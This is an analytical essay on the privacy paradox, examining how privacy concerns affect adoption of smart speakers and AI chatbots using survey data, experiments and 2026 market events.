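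These effects are small, so knowing how worried someone is only slightly helps to predict what they do. The simple correlation between concern about institutions and precautions against them was 0.25, so differences in concern account for about 6% of the differences in precautions. If both followed a bell curve, 58% of the more worried half of users would take more precautions than the median user, compared with 42% of the less worried half.

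Earlier studies may have found no link between privacy attitudes and behaviour because they asked people about privacy in general and then watched them do something specific. Dienlin and Trepte argued in 2015 that the two measures have to match, just as a general question about health would be a poor guide to whether someone flosses. The pizza experiment has this flaw. But a mismatch can't explain every gap, because the MIT students' views on tracking didn't predict their choice of wallet either. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, cite other studies in which fairly specific attitudes failed to predict behaviour, including one where people's views on app privacy didn't predict which apps they downloaded.

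The source of the data may also matter. Wang and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their precautions, and someone who has just said they worry about privacy may want to appear careful. The MIT study recorded what students did, but only for a few decisions during one sign-up, while the surveys covered habits. A person could easily rush through a form and still think carefully about what to post.

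Colnago and colleagues looked for the opposite gap, in people who say they don't care about privacy but act to protect it. They mention US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who seemed to belittle online privacy concerns in a speech. After the speech, in 2009, a law professor had his students compile a dossier on Scalia from the internet. It included Scalia's home address and phone number and his wife's personal email address. Scalia said the exercise was legal but showed "abominably poor judgment".

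To see how common it is to dismiss privacy while protecting it, Colnago and colleagues collected a list of protective behaviours from 60 Americans and asked another 255 about ten behaviours drawn at random from the list. The vast majority did most of the things they were asked about. Three days later, 73 of these people responded to general statements about privacy, and most of them dismissed it in some way despite their protective behaviour. When the researchers asked some of them why, their reasons included having acted for a purpose other than privacy and thinking that concern was called for only in certain situations.

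The researchers defined protecting privacy broadly, following the psychologist Irwin Altman, who considered even lowering one's voice near strangers a way of regulating privacy. Almost everyone protects their privacy under that definition, so the finding is of little use in predicting who would refuse a particular product. But it does show that people who say "I have nothing to hide" are not necessarily indifferent to privacy. A company whose customers seemed relaxed about privacy in a survey could still be surprised by their reaction to a new feature.

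### Whether behaviour shows what people want

Athey and colleagues point out that their results could support opposite policies. On one reading, choices are better evidence than surveys, because telling a pollster that privacy matters takes no effort. If people abandon the preference as soon as acting on it takes a little effort, it was never strong, and laws based on surveys would burden companies to protect something people barely value. ITIF relies on a similar argument.

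Under this reading, it is hard to decide which choice to believe. Some students would evidently have taken one wallet if it came first and a different one if it didn't. Their choices show a tendency to take the first option, but little about who they wanted to be able to see their transactions. The gap between buying and selling prices raises the same problem, because both prices reflect people's choices yet differ by a factor of five.

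The opposite reading is that friction and ignorance keep people from getting the privacy they want. Colnago and colleagues favour this view. Some of the best evidence comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), a field experiment that randomised websites' consent banners for cookies, the small files that sites use to track people. When an option took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards the easier ones, and many closed the banner without choosing. At MIT, 55% of students tried to add the encryption step, but only about half of them managed it, and the rest went back to the easier route. Those who failed presumably still wanted encryption. But friction doesn't explain everything, since visitors in the cookie experiment accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner's design wasn't manipulative.

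Many economists add that people are tempted by the immediate benefit of a service, put too little weight on the distant harm from lost privacy, and later regret it. Cofone thinks uncertainty is the better explanation. Nobody knows how likely a given disclosure is to hurt them, so it can be reasonable to take a definite benefit now over protection from a harm that may never come. Rules that help people stick to their plans would address temptation. If the problem is uncertainty, people need clearer information and a right to have data deleted later.

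Cofone tested this by offering 357 Americans a choice between two Starbucks vouchers, one worth $5 and one worth $7 that required them to let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once, or wait a week and choose after learning more about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same date either way. People afraid of being tempted by the larger voucher should want to commit to the private one early, while people unsure of the risk should want to wait. Cofone therefore made waiting cost one group a dollar and choosing at once cost another group a dollar.

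In the group that had to pay to wait, 14% did so, while in the group that had to pay to choose early, 10% paid and took the private voucher. Cofone takes this as a sign that people value flexibility more than locking in privacy, and adds that 61% waited when choosing early cost a dollar, compared with 22% when neither option cost anything. But people who only wanted a bigger voucher would also have waited, so the 61% isn't good evidence of uncertainty. It is fairer to compare the 17 people who paid to wait with the 12 who paid to lock in privacy, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The experiment also left out the temptation that matters most for adoption, since, as Cofone acknowledges, people may be tempted by an app itself, which comes with data collection.

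If choices reveal preferences, as the first reading assumes, the vouchers are evidence that some people do value privacy. In the two groups where choosing early cost nothing extra, 23% of people immediately took $5 instead of $7 to keep their name and favourite coffee off an obscure website. That is a sizeable minority for such harmless information.

The law scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that a single choice doesn't show how much someone values privacy in general. As Cofone summarises the argument, people who claim there is a paradox confuse particular decisions with general attitudes. People who tell a pollster that they value privacy are expressing a general attitude, but when they hand over an email address for a discount, they are judging one risk, with one kind of data, in one setting. If a woman gives a clothes shop her email address, that doesn't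 show that she would also give it her medical records, or that she cares less about privacy than she says.

If a decision about a particular product reveals little about someone's general attitude to privacy, then people's use of loyalty cards is a poor reason to repeal privacy laws. But the attitude is then also a poor guide to what that person will buy, which leaves less reason to expect consumers to restrain companies. Someone could value privacy highly and still accept every product, judging the risk of each to be small.

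People may also accept products because they think refusal is pointless. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling. In the privacy calculus, resigned people can be very worried and still have a low *C* for any one product. If a dozen companies already have your location, giving it to a thirteenth does you little further harm. Such people would look indifferent in sales figures, though they might be among the first to welcome a product that actually protected them.

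Evidence on resignation is mixed. In a 2024 study by van Ooijen and colleagues, people who weren't cynical about privacy protected themselves more as they felt more vulnerable to data breaches, while more cynical people protected themselves less as they felt more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues expected a similar result, but found that the link between concern and precautions was slightly stronger among cynical people. This may be because they measured cynicism by asking whether people were motivated to protect their privacy, so someone who had never cared would score as highly as someone who had given up. People with high scores were a little less worried than others, which sounds more like apathy than resignation. To test Draper and Turow's idea, researchers would need to identify people who are worried and think nothing will help, then offer them protection that works.

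### What a small correlation means for adoption

Privacy concern could affect sales despite the small correlations. Suppose that 35% of people own a product, that eagerness to buy it follows a bell curve, and that eagerness has a correlation of −0.2 with privacy concern. Ownership would then be about 29% in the more worried half of the population and 41% in the less worried half. If the worry itself caused the difference, reducing everyone's worry by one standard deviation would raise ownership from 35% to about 43%. With a correlation of −0.1, ownership would rise to about 39%. A manufacturer would care about either increase, even though worry would be a poor predictor of whether any particular person owned the product.

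A figure of −0.2 may not be realistic for adoption. The correlations in the survey by Wang and colleagues concern precautions by people who already use social media, and a person can take precautions without giving anything up. Baruh and colleagues found no link between privacy concern and the use of social networks, where staying away means missing out on contact with friends. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which privacy concerns about voice assistants were not significantly related to people's intention to adopt them. But Baruh and colleagues did find that people with more privacy concerns used online services less, and *The Use of Financial Apps*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, found that people used data-sharing apps less when they saw more privacy risk and more when they saw more benefit.

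Experiments on the paradox may also understate how much worry slows sales of new devices. In most of them, giving up data was the easy option and protecting it took effort. With a new device, the easy option is not to buy it, so even a mild worry could make someone put off the purchase. The same worry would probably have little effect when a company adds an AI assistant to software that people already have, because they keep the assistant if they do nothing.

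Much also depends on how useful the product is. Wang and colleagues describe a German study by Meier and colleagues of an app that warned people when they had been near someone with Covid-19. Concern about privacy made people less likely to use the app, but the effect was weaker at times when they saw more benefit in it, as the privacy calculus predicts. A company could therefore win over many objectors by making its product more useful, even if privacy didn't improve and users stayed just as worried.

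## Refusing to buy: smart speakers

Smart speakers are easy to refuse because nobody needs one. They also put an internet-connected microphone in the home, so if privacy objections stop people from buying any kind of product, they should stop people from buying smart speakers.

A smart speaker's microphones stay on so that it can respond to a wake word such as "Alexa". Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, explain that the device processes speech itself until it detects the wake word, then sends the user's command to the maker's servers. But if it mistakes another sound for the wake word, it sends whatever comes next. By default the company keeps a log of commands, which the owner can review and delete in an app. Most speakers also have a button that mutes the microphones.

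### Ownership since 2017

Amazon launched the first smart speaker, the Echo, in November 2014. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) has data from 2017 onward on the share of Americans aged 12 and over who own one.

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

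Ownership grew by 11 points in the first year and by four to six points a year until 2021, then hardly moved from 2022 to 2025. The 2026 figure of 39%, or about 112 million people, may mark a new rise, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) puts ownership among adults at 35% in February 2026. The research firm Parks Associates found a speaker or a smart display in half of American homes with internet access, but it counted households rather than people (Advanced Television, 2026).

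### The reasons non-owners gave

In spring 2019, Edison Research and the broadcaster NPR surveyed 829 people who didn't own a smart speaker. According to *6 Reasons Consumers Don’t Own Smart Speakers, and Which Ones Matter* (2019), 60% of them said the main reason was that they didn't need one, and 43% had no interest at all in owning one. Privacy probably wasn't the deciding factor for many of that 43%, unless it was why they had no interest.

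The other 57% of non-owners had at least some interest, so a privacy objection could more easily have been decisive for them. Of these people, 63% said that worry about hackers kept them from buying, 55% said that the constant listening did, and 53% said that the price did. Since people could give several reasons, at least 16% must have cited both hackers and price, and they might still have found a more secure speaker too expensive. At most 47% cited hackers but not price, which would be about a fifth of the whole population, since 23% already owned a speaker. The number of people for whom worry about hackers was decisive could be far smaller, or even zero, because 37% of the interested non-owners said they didn't need a speaker. Only 11% of all non-owners were very interested.

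In surveys by the trade site Voicebot, described in *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020), the share of people without a smart speaker who gave the reason "I am concerned the device will record what I'm saying" rose from 16% in 2018 to 23% in 2019 and 33% in 2020. This rise is too large to have come only from less worried people buying speakers and leaving the group. Edison Research found that people without a speaker fell from 82% to 73% of the population in those two years. Even if nobody with this worry had bought one, the 16% would have grown only to about 18%.

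So the worry did spread, but Voicebot also accepted several answers from each person, and the 33% may include many who wouldn't have bought a speaker anyway. Liao, Vitak and colleagues found a much lower figure in *Understanding the Role of Privacy and Trust in Intelligent Personal Assistant Adoption*. In January 2018 they asked 425 people an open question about their main reason for not using the voice assistant on their phone, and only 28 (7%) mentioned privacy or trust. All the respondents already owned the phone, though, so they were refusing a feature rather than a purchase.

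The highest figure comes from a Hub Entertainment Research survey of 2,500 American adults. MediaPost's *Privacy Concerns Hamper Smart Speaker Growth* (2020) reports that 66% of people who had no speaker and didn't intend to get one called privacy an important concern, as did 59% of regular users of voice commands. Since most of those users share the concern, it can't be enough on its own to keep people away.

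The two percentages allow a rough estimate of the effect. In Hub's survey, 44% of people owned a speaker. Suppose that 59% of all owners and 66% of everyone else called privacy an important concern. Ownership would then be 41% among people with that concern and 49% among the rest. If the concern caused that whole difference, removing it would raise ownership by about 5 points. Reading the 66% as the share of non-owners who would buy a speaker if not for privacy would instead imply a rise of 37 points. Five points is still more than ten million Americans, so MediaPost's headline could be right even though the 66% is poor evidence for it. The estimate would be too low if non-owners' concerns were also stronger than owners', which a yes-or-no answer can't show.

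### Seventeen people who decided against one

Interviewers can get closer to the objections that change people's decisions because they can ask people how they made up their minds. In the summer of 2017, Lau and colleagues interviewed 17 people around the University of Michigan who had considered getting a smart speaker and decided not to. Nine thought the devices weren't useful enough for the money. The other eight objected on privacy or security grounds. They raised the subject themselves, and the recruitment material hadn't mentioned it.

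Most of the eight distrusted the companies more than the technology. One pointed out that a company can change its terms at any time, so "You basically have to take the company at their word." Others trusted the companies but not their defences against hackers. Almost all 17 could see the convenience of a speaker, and some of the privacy objectors said they might get one if someone dealt with their concerns, so privacy was probably the deciding factor for them.

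Eight out of 17 doesn't estimate the share in the whole population, because Lau and colleagues excluded anyone whose main reason for not buying was the price and anyone who had never thought about owning a speaker. The second group alone must have been very large in 2017. The interviews show that objections were decisive for some people, but not how many.

### Whether owners worry less

Liao and colleagues surveyed 1,160 staff at two American universities, of whom 29% owned a smart speaker. Owners were less worried than non-owners about what happened to the assistant's data and more confident that it was safe. With other characteristics held constant, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with 39% lower odds of owning a speaker, equivalent to a chance of about 20% instead of 29%. The 52% of non-owners who were confident they would never buy a speaker also worried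 more about the assistant's data than those who were undecided.

A year later, however, NPR and Edison Research found that about as many owners as non-owners worried about privacy. The difference between the findings may be partly statistical. Liao and colleagues found that owners worried less about speakers than non-owners who were equally worried about phone apps, but also that owners tended to worry more about phone apps. Since people who worry about phone apps tend to worry about speakers too, these two differences would partly cancel out in a simple comparison of percentages. Owners may therefore worry as much as anyone, but less about their speaker than their worry about phone apps would suggest. That would fit the focus groups in *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, where users were less concerned about voice assistants than non-users but just as concerned about privacy in general.

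The samples also differed. The university staff, 92% of whom had a degree, answered in January 2018, when speakers were newer. By 2019 many more people had speakers, and some of them had presumably bought one despite misgivings.

Even if owners do worry less about their speakers, it isn't clear why. People who worry less may be more likely to buy one, or owning one may make people worry less, because nothing bad has happened or because they have talked themselves into trusting the company. Lau and colleagues also interviewed 17 users, and concluded that these users trusted the speaker companies mainly because they had to in order to use the product. Some reassured themselves that storing everyone's conversations would take too much space. One already gave Amazon so much information that a little more hardly seemed to matter. That user's attitude is close to the resignation that Draper and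 Turow describe, and it could have come before or after the purchase.

Comparing owners who chose their speaker with owners who were given one might help separate cause from effect. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 47% of owners had received their speaker as a gift, so they had never decided to buy it. If low worry leads people to buy, those who chose their speaker should be less worried than those who were given one. If living with a speaker lowers worry, both groups should be about equally worried after the same length of time. Liao and colleagues did not publish this comparison. It would be imperfect, since people tend not to give speakers to friends who would hate them, but better than comparing owners with non-owners.

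### The listening reports of 2019

In April 2019 journalists reported that contractors were listening to recordings from Amazon's voice assistant to correct its mistakes. Similar reports about Google, Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and the messaging company LINE followed over the summer. Contractors described private conversations they had heard, and some handed over recordings. This was a far more concrete grievance than the general fear of an open microphone, and the reports confirmed part of what the distrustful non-users had suspected.

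The companies changed their settings but kept human review. Apple suspended it, apologised, and later resumed it only for users who opted in. Google also made it opt-in. Amazon left it on by default and added a way to opt out.

In Voicebot's surveys, the share of American adults who were moderately or very concerned about the privacy of smart speakers rose from 46% in January 2019 to 53% a year later. Voicebot suggested that 2020 might be the first year when smart speakers gained fewer new users than the year before, and that privacy might be a bigger cause than the weak economy.

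Ownership kept growing after the reports. Edison Research, which surveys people early in the year, found that it rose by 5 percentage points in the year before the reports, 4 in the next year and 6 in the year after that. Growth flattened only around 2022, which is late for a reaction to news from 2019.

This is fairly good evidence that the reports didn't cause a collapse in sales, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. The pandemic kept people at home for much of 2020 and may have hidden such a loss by increasing demand for speakers. The reports also covered nearly every big maker, so there is no good comparison. Edison Research interviewed 2,050 people in 2026, and sampling error in surveys of about that size would make a loss of one or two percentage points hard to detect.

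The evidence that privacy worries reduce use is weaker. In the 2019 NPR and Edison Research survey, 69% of owners used their speaker every day, 44% used it more than when they first got it, and 21% used it less. In MarTech's *Privacy issues may be hurting smart speaker market growth* (2019), Greg Sterling inferred that privacy worries explained why the 21% used their speakers less, though the survey results included no reason for the decline. Boredom would also explain it. Most of the users Lau and colleagues interviewed in 2017 had tried many features at first and then settled on a few, such as music and alarms.

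*Privacy and smart speakers* (2021) is a survey of British owners of Amazon and Google speakers, conducted after the revelations. One of the owners' strongest concerns was third parties, such as contractors, listening to recordings, yet few regularly did anything to protect themselves. Those with certain concerns did somewhat more. The survey covered only people still using a speaker, so it missed anyone upset enough to get rid of theirs.

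### Alexa+ and the end of local processing

A speaker that never sent its owner's voice to the company would answer many of these objections. Amazon offered something close to this to American customers who used any of three Echo models in English. Its "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting made the device process the audio itself. Amazon removed the setting on March 28, 2025, because its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers, as Newsday reported. It moved the affected customers to a setting under which Amazon receives their recordings but does not save them.

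Amazon said that less than 0.03% of its customers had used the old setting. Most of the others couldn't have used it, because it didn't support their device, country or language. But even if only one customer in ten was eligible, fewer than 0.3% of those had turned it on. That is very low, though it is weak evidence of demand among people who refused to buy an Echo. Those who most disliked the idea of sending their voice to Amazon were presumably not its customers.

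The new features belong to Alexa+, a version of the assistant that can hold longer conversations and carry out tasks for the user. It had just over 100,000 users on May 1, 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (2025). Amazon (2025) reported "millions of customers" in its second-quarter results. Nine months after the launch, Amazon reported tens of millions and said people were having twice as many conversations with the assistant. Amazon has since opened Alexa+ to all its American customers.

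Not all of these people chose Alexa+. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* reports that Amazon switched some members of its Prime subscription service to Alexa+ without asking them first, so those who disliked it had to switch back rather than decline to buy it. Some complained about the new voice, unsolicited responses and a sense of being monitored. They could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", but TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* describes Reddit users who said the command didn't always work. Forum complaints aren't enough to establish how common the feeling was. The customer totals aren't evidence of acceptance either, unless Amazon also publishes how many people switched back.

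### A device that did too little

Growth may have slowed because most people had little use for a smart speaker. In 2019, lack of need was the most common reason non-owners gave for not having one, and many owners used theirs mostly to play music and set alarms. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in worldwide shipments in 2026, which it attributes to tight household budgets, a lack of new hardware ideas, owners keeping their old speakers longer, and competition from assistants on phones and tablets.

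If fear of a listening device were enough to stop people from buying one, it should have held back smartphones too. They also have microphones and voice assistants, and people carry them all day. By Edison Research's figures, smartphone ownership rose from 10% in 2009 to 83% nine years later, while smart speaker ownership rose from 7% to 39% over nine years.

Alexa+ could become a better test, because it makes the speaker more capable while removing a privacy option. Ownership should now rise if uselessness was the main obstacle, and stall or fall if privacy was. The 4-point rise that Edison Research found between 2025 and 2026 fits the first prediction, but Pew Research Center's lower figure casts some doubt on it, and Alexa+ was not yet open to everyone in January 2026.

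The two explanations are also compatible. Six of the 17 users Lau and colleagues interviewed said they got a speaker only because it was on sale. For people like them, a speaker is worth so little more than its price that even a mild worry about privacy could stop them from buying one, though the same worry wouldn't make them give up their phone. Privacy objections have therefore probably reduced sales somewhat, perhaps lowering ownership by a few percentage points, largely because the speakers offered so little benefit.

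## AI chatbots: high worry and growing use

Chatbots can do far more for most people than smart speakers can. They write, translate, explain and program, and people tell them things they would not tell a smart speaker. In the privacy calculus, both the benefit *B* and the privacy cost *C* are probably much larger, so chatbots are a better test of whether strong worries can keep people from using a useful product.

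ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). OpenAI's Adam Fry told the newsletter Big Technology that it had 1.2 billion by early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. These are OpenAI's own counts. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) calls the delay the first real sign of OpenAI missing its forecasts. CTV News attributes the delay to stronger competition.

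*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used one, which should count more people than asking whether they use one now, so the real growth was probably larger. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. Since 51% of adults didn't use chatbots, at least 20% must have used one while expecting AI to make their information less secure.

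Pew Research Center (2026) also asked the survey's 2,502 non-users why they don't use chatbots. Their major reasons included lack of interest (60%), concern about how their personal information would be used (54%), distrust of the answers (45%), and not knowing how to use a chatbot (29%). Only 3% said fear of being judged was a major reason. The 54% concerned about personal information is far above Eurostat's 7%, probably because Pew let people name several major reasons instead of asking for the main one.

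At most 40% of non-users, or about 20% of all adults, can have named privacy as a major reason for not using chatbots without also naming lack of interest. The clearest cases of privacy preventing adoption would be people who wanted to use a chatbot but stayed away over privacy. Only 16% of non-users said that lack of interest played no part in their decision, so this group can't exceed about 8% of adults unless privacy worries caused other non-users' lack of interest. Some of these people may be delaying rather than refusing, since 20% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot within a year.

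Some people who don't use chatbots still use AI. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which means at least 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot. Search engines show these summaries by default, so these people didn't have to decide to adopt an AI product.

### Concern and knowledge among users

The most detailed recent evidence on users comes from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60% didn't know whether the company behind their assistant trained its AI models on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

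Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting their history, adjusting what the assistant remembers, using it while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy. With other characteristics held constant, people who knew their assistant's training policy took 0.34 more measures than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that privacy behaviour is a problem of information rather than preference.

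That conclusion is too strong. Knowing the policy is a yes-or-no variable, while concern can vary by four points. Going from the lowest to the highest level of concern corresponds to a difference of 0.67 measures, twice the difference associated with knowing the policy. Knowledge and concern are also about equally reliable predictors, with *t*-statistics (estimates divided by their margins of uncertainty) of 6.1 and 5.8. All the factors in the model together explain only 18% of the differences between users.

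It also isn't clear that knowledge comes first, since someone who opens the settings to delete their history may learn about the training policy there. In the MIT experiment, showing students a comparison of the wallets' privacy did little to make them choose more carefully. Still, people can't object to a practice they haven't heard of, and many users have the facts wrong. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) tested 224 European workers who used ChatGPT. On average, they answered 36% of the questions about its data practices correctly, and 90% wrongly believed that the privacy policy guaranteed to anonymise their personal information.

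### What users would pay for privacy

Zou also ran a choice experiment to put a price on users' concerns. Six times, each person was shown two imaginary subscription plans and could choose either or neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether they allowed three practices: staff reading conversations, the company training its models on them, and sponsored content in the answers.

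Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model for inferring how much people value each feature of a product. It gives each plan a score

*A* = *r* × Review + *t* × Training + *s* × Sponsored + *p* × Price

where Review, Training and Sponsored are 1 if the plan allows the practice and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *r*, *t*, *s* and *p* are estimated from people's choices, and all four are negative, because each practice and each extra dollar makes a plan less attractive. The probability that someone picks plan 1 over plan 2 is

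exp(*A*₁) / (exp(*A*₁) + exp(*A*₂))

so two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance. Dividing *r* by *p* gives the price cut that would exactly make up for human review, which came to $11.20 a month. A $5 plan with human review and a $16.20 plan without it would then be equally popular, if they were otherwise the same.

The values also depended on how sensitive the task was.

| Practice avoided | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
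|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | little change | little change |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The model adds the effects, so avoiding all three practices is worth $20.63 a month to the average user. That user would barely pay $20 for a plan free of all three, and wouldn't pay that much to avoid any one of them. If avoiding sponsored answers is worth $6.46 regardless of how sensitive the task is, the same plan is worth about $18 for non-sensitive tasks and $26 for highly sensitive ones. The most concerned users valued privacy more than average, at more than $15 for avoiding human review and almost $7 for avoiding training.

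People place surprisingly little value on keeping their words out of AI training, given how much of the public debate concerns it. Zou suggests that users mind a person reading their words far more than a model training on them. That fits the reaction to the contractors who listened to smart speaker recordings. If Zou is right, a company could stop having people read users' chats, the practice users dislike most, and still train on everything they write.

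These dollar figures are probably too high, because nobody had to pay. An extra dollar on the monthly price lowered a plan's chance of being chosen by only about one percentage point. Zou divides the effect of privacy by the effect of price, so people appear to value privacy more if they care less about price when the bill is imaginary. If paying real money made them twice as sensitive to price without changing how they felt about privacy, the estimated value of avoiding human review would fall from $11.20 to $5.60.

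The bigger limitation for adoption is that the experiment can measure how users trade privacy against price, but not how many people refuse to use chatbots. Everyone in the survey already used an AI assistant, and Zou excluded the "neither" answers from the estimates. Someone who would never use an assistant if the company's staff might read their chats would answer "neither" when offered two plans that both allow this. The estimates would then leave out an objection that decides whether that person uses an assistant.

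### Privacy costs against benefits

Predicting adoption requires comparing these drawbacks with what people gain from chatbots. Surveys measure that gain only roughly. In the Pew Research Center survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity, including 21% who said they helped a lot. Payments put a minimum dollar value on upgrading to a better plan, because people who pay must think the upgrade is worth at least its price. But only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and payments don't measure how much the free version is worth to everyone else.

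As a rough check, the privacy calculus implies that if the average user really would give up $20.63 a month to avoid the three practices, a typical user who knowingly accepts all of them must get at least that much value from the chatbot. This is plausible for people who use one at work every day. It is less plausible for the 31% of chatbot users in Pew's survey who use one less often than several times a week. Many of them probably don't know about the practices, or would pay much less to avoid them than they say.

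OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT ads reached a rate of $1 billion in revenue a year less than 200 days after their launch. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most about 8 cents per user per month, compared with the $6.46 that American users said they would pay to avoid sponsored answers. OpenAI doesn't show ads to everyone, but even if only one user in ten saw them, the revenue would be about 80 cents a month for each person who did. The number of users kept growing as the ads spread, so either the ads bothered people much less than they had said, or people found the chatbot useful enough to put up with them.

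### Using chatbots less

Nirschl and colleagues found that workers with more general concern about online privacy used ChatGPT less often at work and for fewer kinds of task. The standardised effects were small, at −0.14 for frequency and −0.17 for variety. If worry and frequency both followed a bell curve, about 46% of the more worried half would use ChatGPT more often than the median worker, compared with 54% of the less worried half.

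These links appeared only among the 121 workers whose employers had no policy on generative AI, or none that they knew of, with effects of −0.23 and −0.26. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that workers rely on their own judgment when nobody tells them what is allowed. However, only 103 workers had employers with a policy, so the researchers could easily have missed a weaker effect in that group. Those workers used ChatGPT for more kinds of task, even though many of the policies restricted what they could enter. Permission may have reassured them, or employers that welcomed AI may have been more likely to write a policy.

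The study also has some limits as evidence about today's chatbots. Nirschl and colleagues collected their data around early 2024, when paid versions that kept workplace data out of training were new. All the participants already used ChatGPT, so the results don't measure how many workers avoided it.

Some of the worries associated with lower use are not about privacy. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) draws on British surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on society, above all on mental health and the environment. Even perfect data protection might not win over someone who avoids AI because they think data centres use too much energy.

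### Keeping the chatbot but not telling it everything

Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes counts as a user in adoption surveys, even if privacy worries keep them from asking it about a miscarriage. As a result, the company gets less of their sensitive information, and they get less help. To detect this effect, researchers have to ask people what they avoid telling chatbots.

For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and half lived in states that ban abortion. Fifteen felt comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for such questions in general, and 11 had shared personal details, such as symptoms or menstrual cycle dates. Yet 15 deliberately held some information back. One said, "I wanted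 to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't." Another kept her questions general and knew that she got general answers as a result.

Most participants treated abortion differently because they feared prosecution. In the states with bans, six participants avoided asking chatbots about it and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four wouldn't. Few used technical protections such as turning off the chatbot's memory. The sample is small, and Kaleva and colleagues chose participants for variety, so we can't use these counts to estimate how common self-censorship is. They suggest that it depends on what might happen to the person if someone else saw the conversation. Only four participants worried about training, while nine worried about the government monitoring sensitive conversations.

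Zou found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. When people declined to use AI for personal advice, the most common reason was concern about their data. The most common reason was cost for coding, work and looking things up, and distrust for companionship. Privacy objections therefore seem to discourage particular uses of chatbots more than chatbot use as a whole. Many people still ask sensitive questions, though. In Pew Research Center's survey, 42% of chatbot users said they got medical advice from chatbots, and 20% said they turned to them for emotional support or advice.

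A breach can make users more cautious. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 American users without telling them beforehand that the study was about security and privacy. Three had cut back on a tool or given it up because they were unsure how it handled their data. One had used ChatGPT while logged in so that it could tailor its answers to her. After learning that other people's chats had appeared in Google searches, she used it much less, stopped logging in and asked only generic questions. A survey like Pew's would still count her as a user because she hadn't quit.

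These people had rarely chosen their first tool based on information about privacy. Fourteen of the 21 chose mainly by popularity, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of better protection. One reasoned that if something went wrong with a tool as big as ChatGPT, everybody else would have the problem too. If many people think this way, a chatbot's privacy risk seems smaller as it grows, and people can come to trust it more even if the company doesn't change how it treats their data.

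Self-censorship hasn't stopped people from finding new uses for chatbots. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time and for more kinds of tasks. This is compatible with what the interviewees described, since a person can add harmless uses and still refuse to discuss their health.

### Leaving ChatGPT in early 2026

The most visible case of users leaving a chatbot began on February 27, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had been in a dispute with the US defence department and had refused to loosen its limits on military use. That day Anthropic lost its contract, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified work. According to Republic World (2026), Anthropic had cited concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

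U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday from the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775%. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) describes social media users calling on others to drop ChatGPT.

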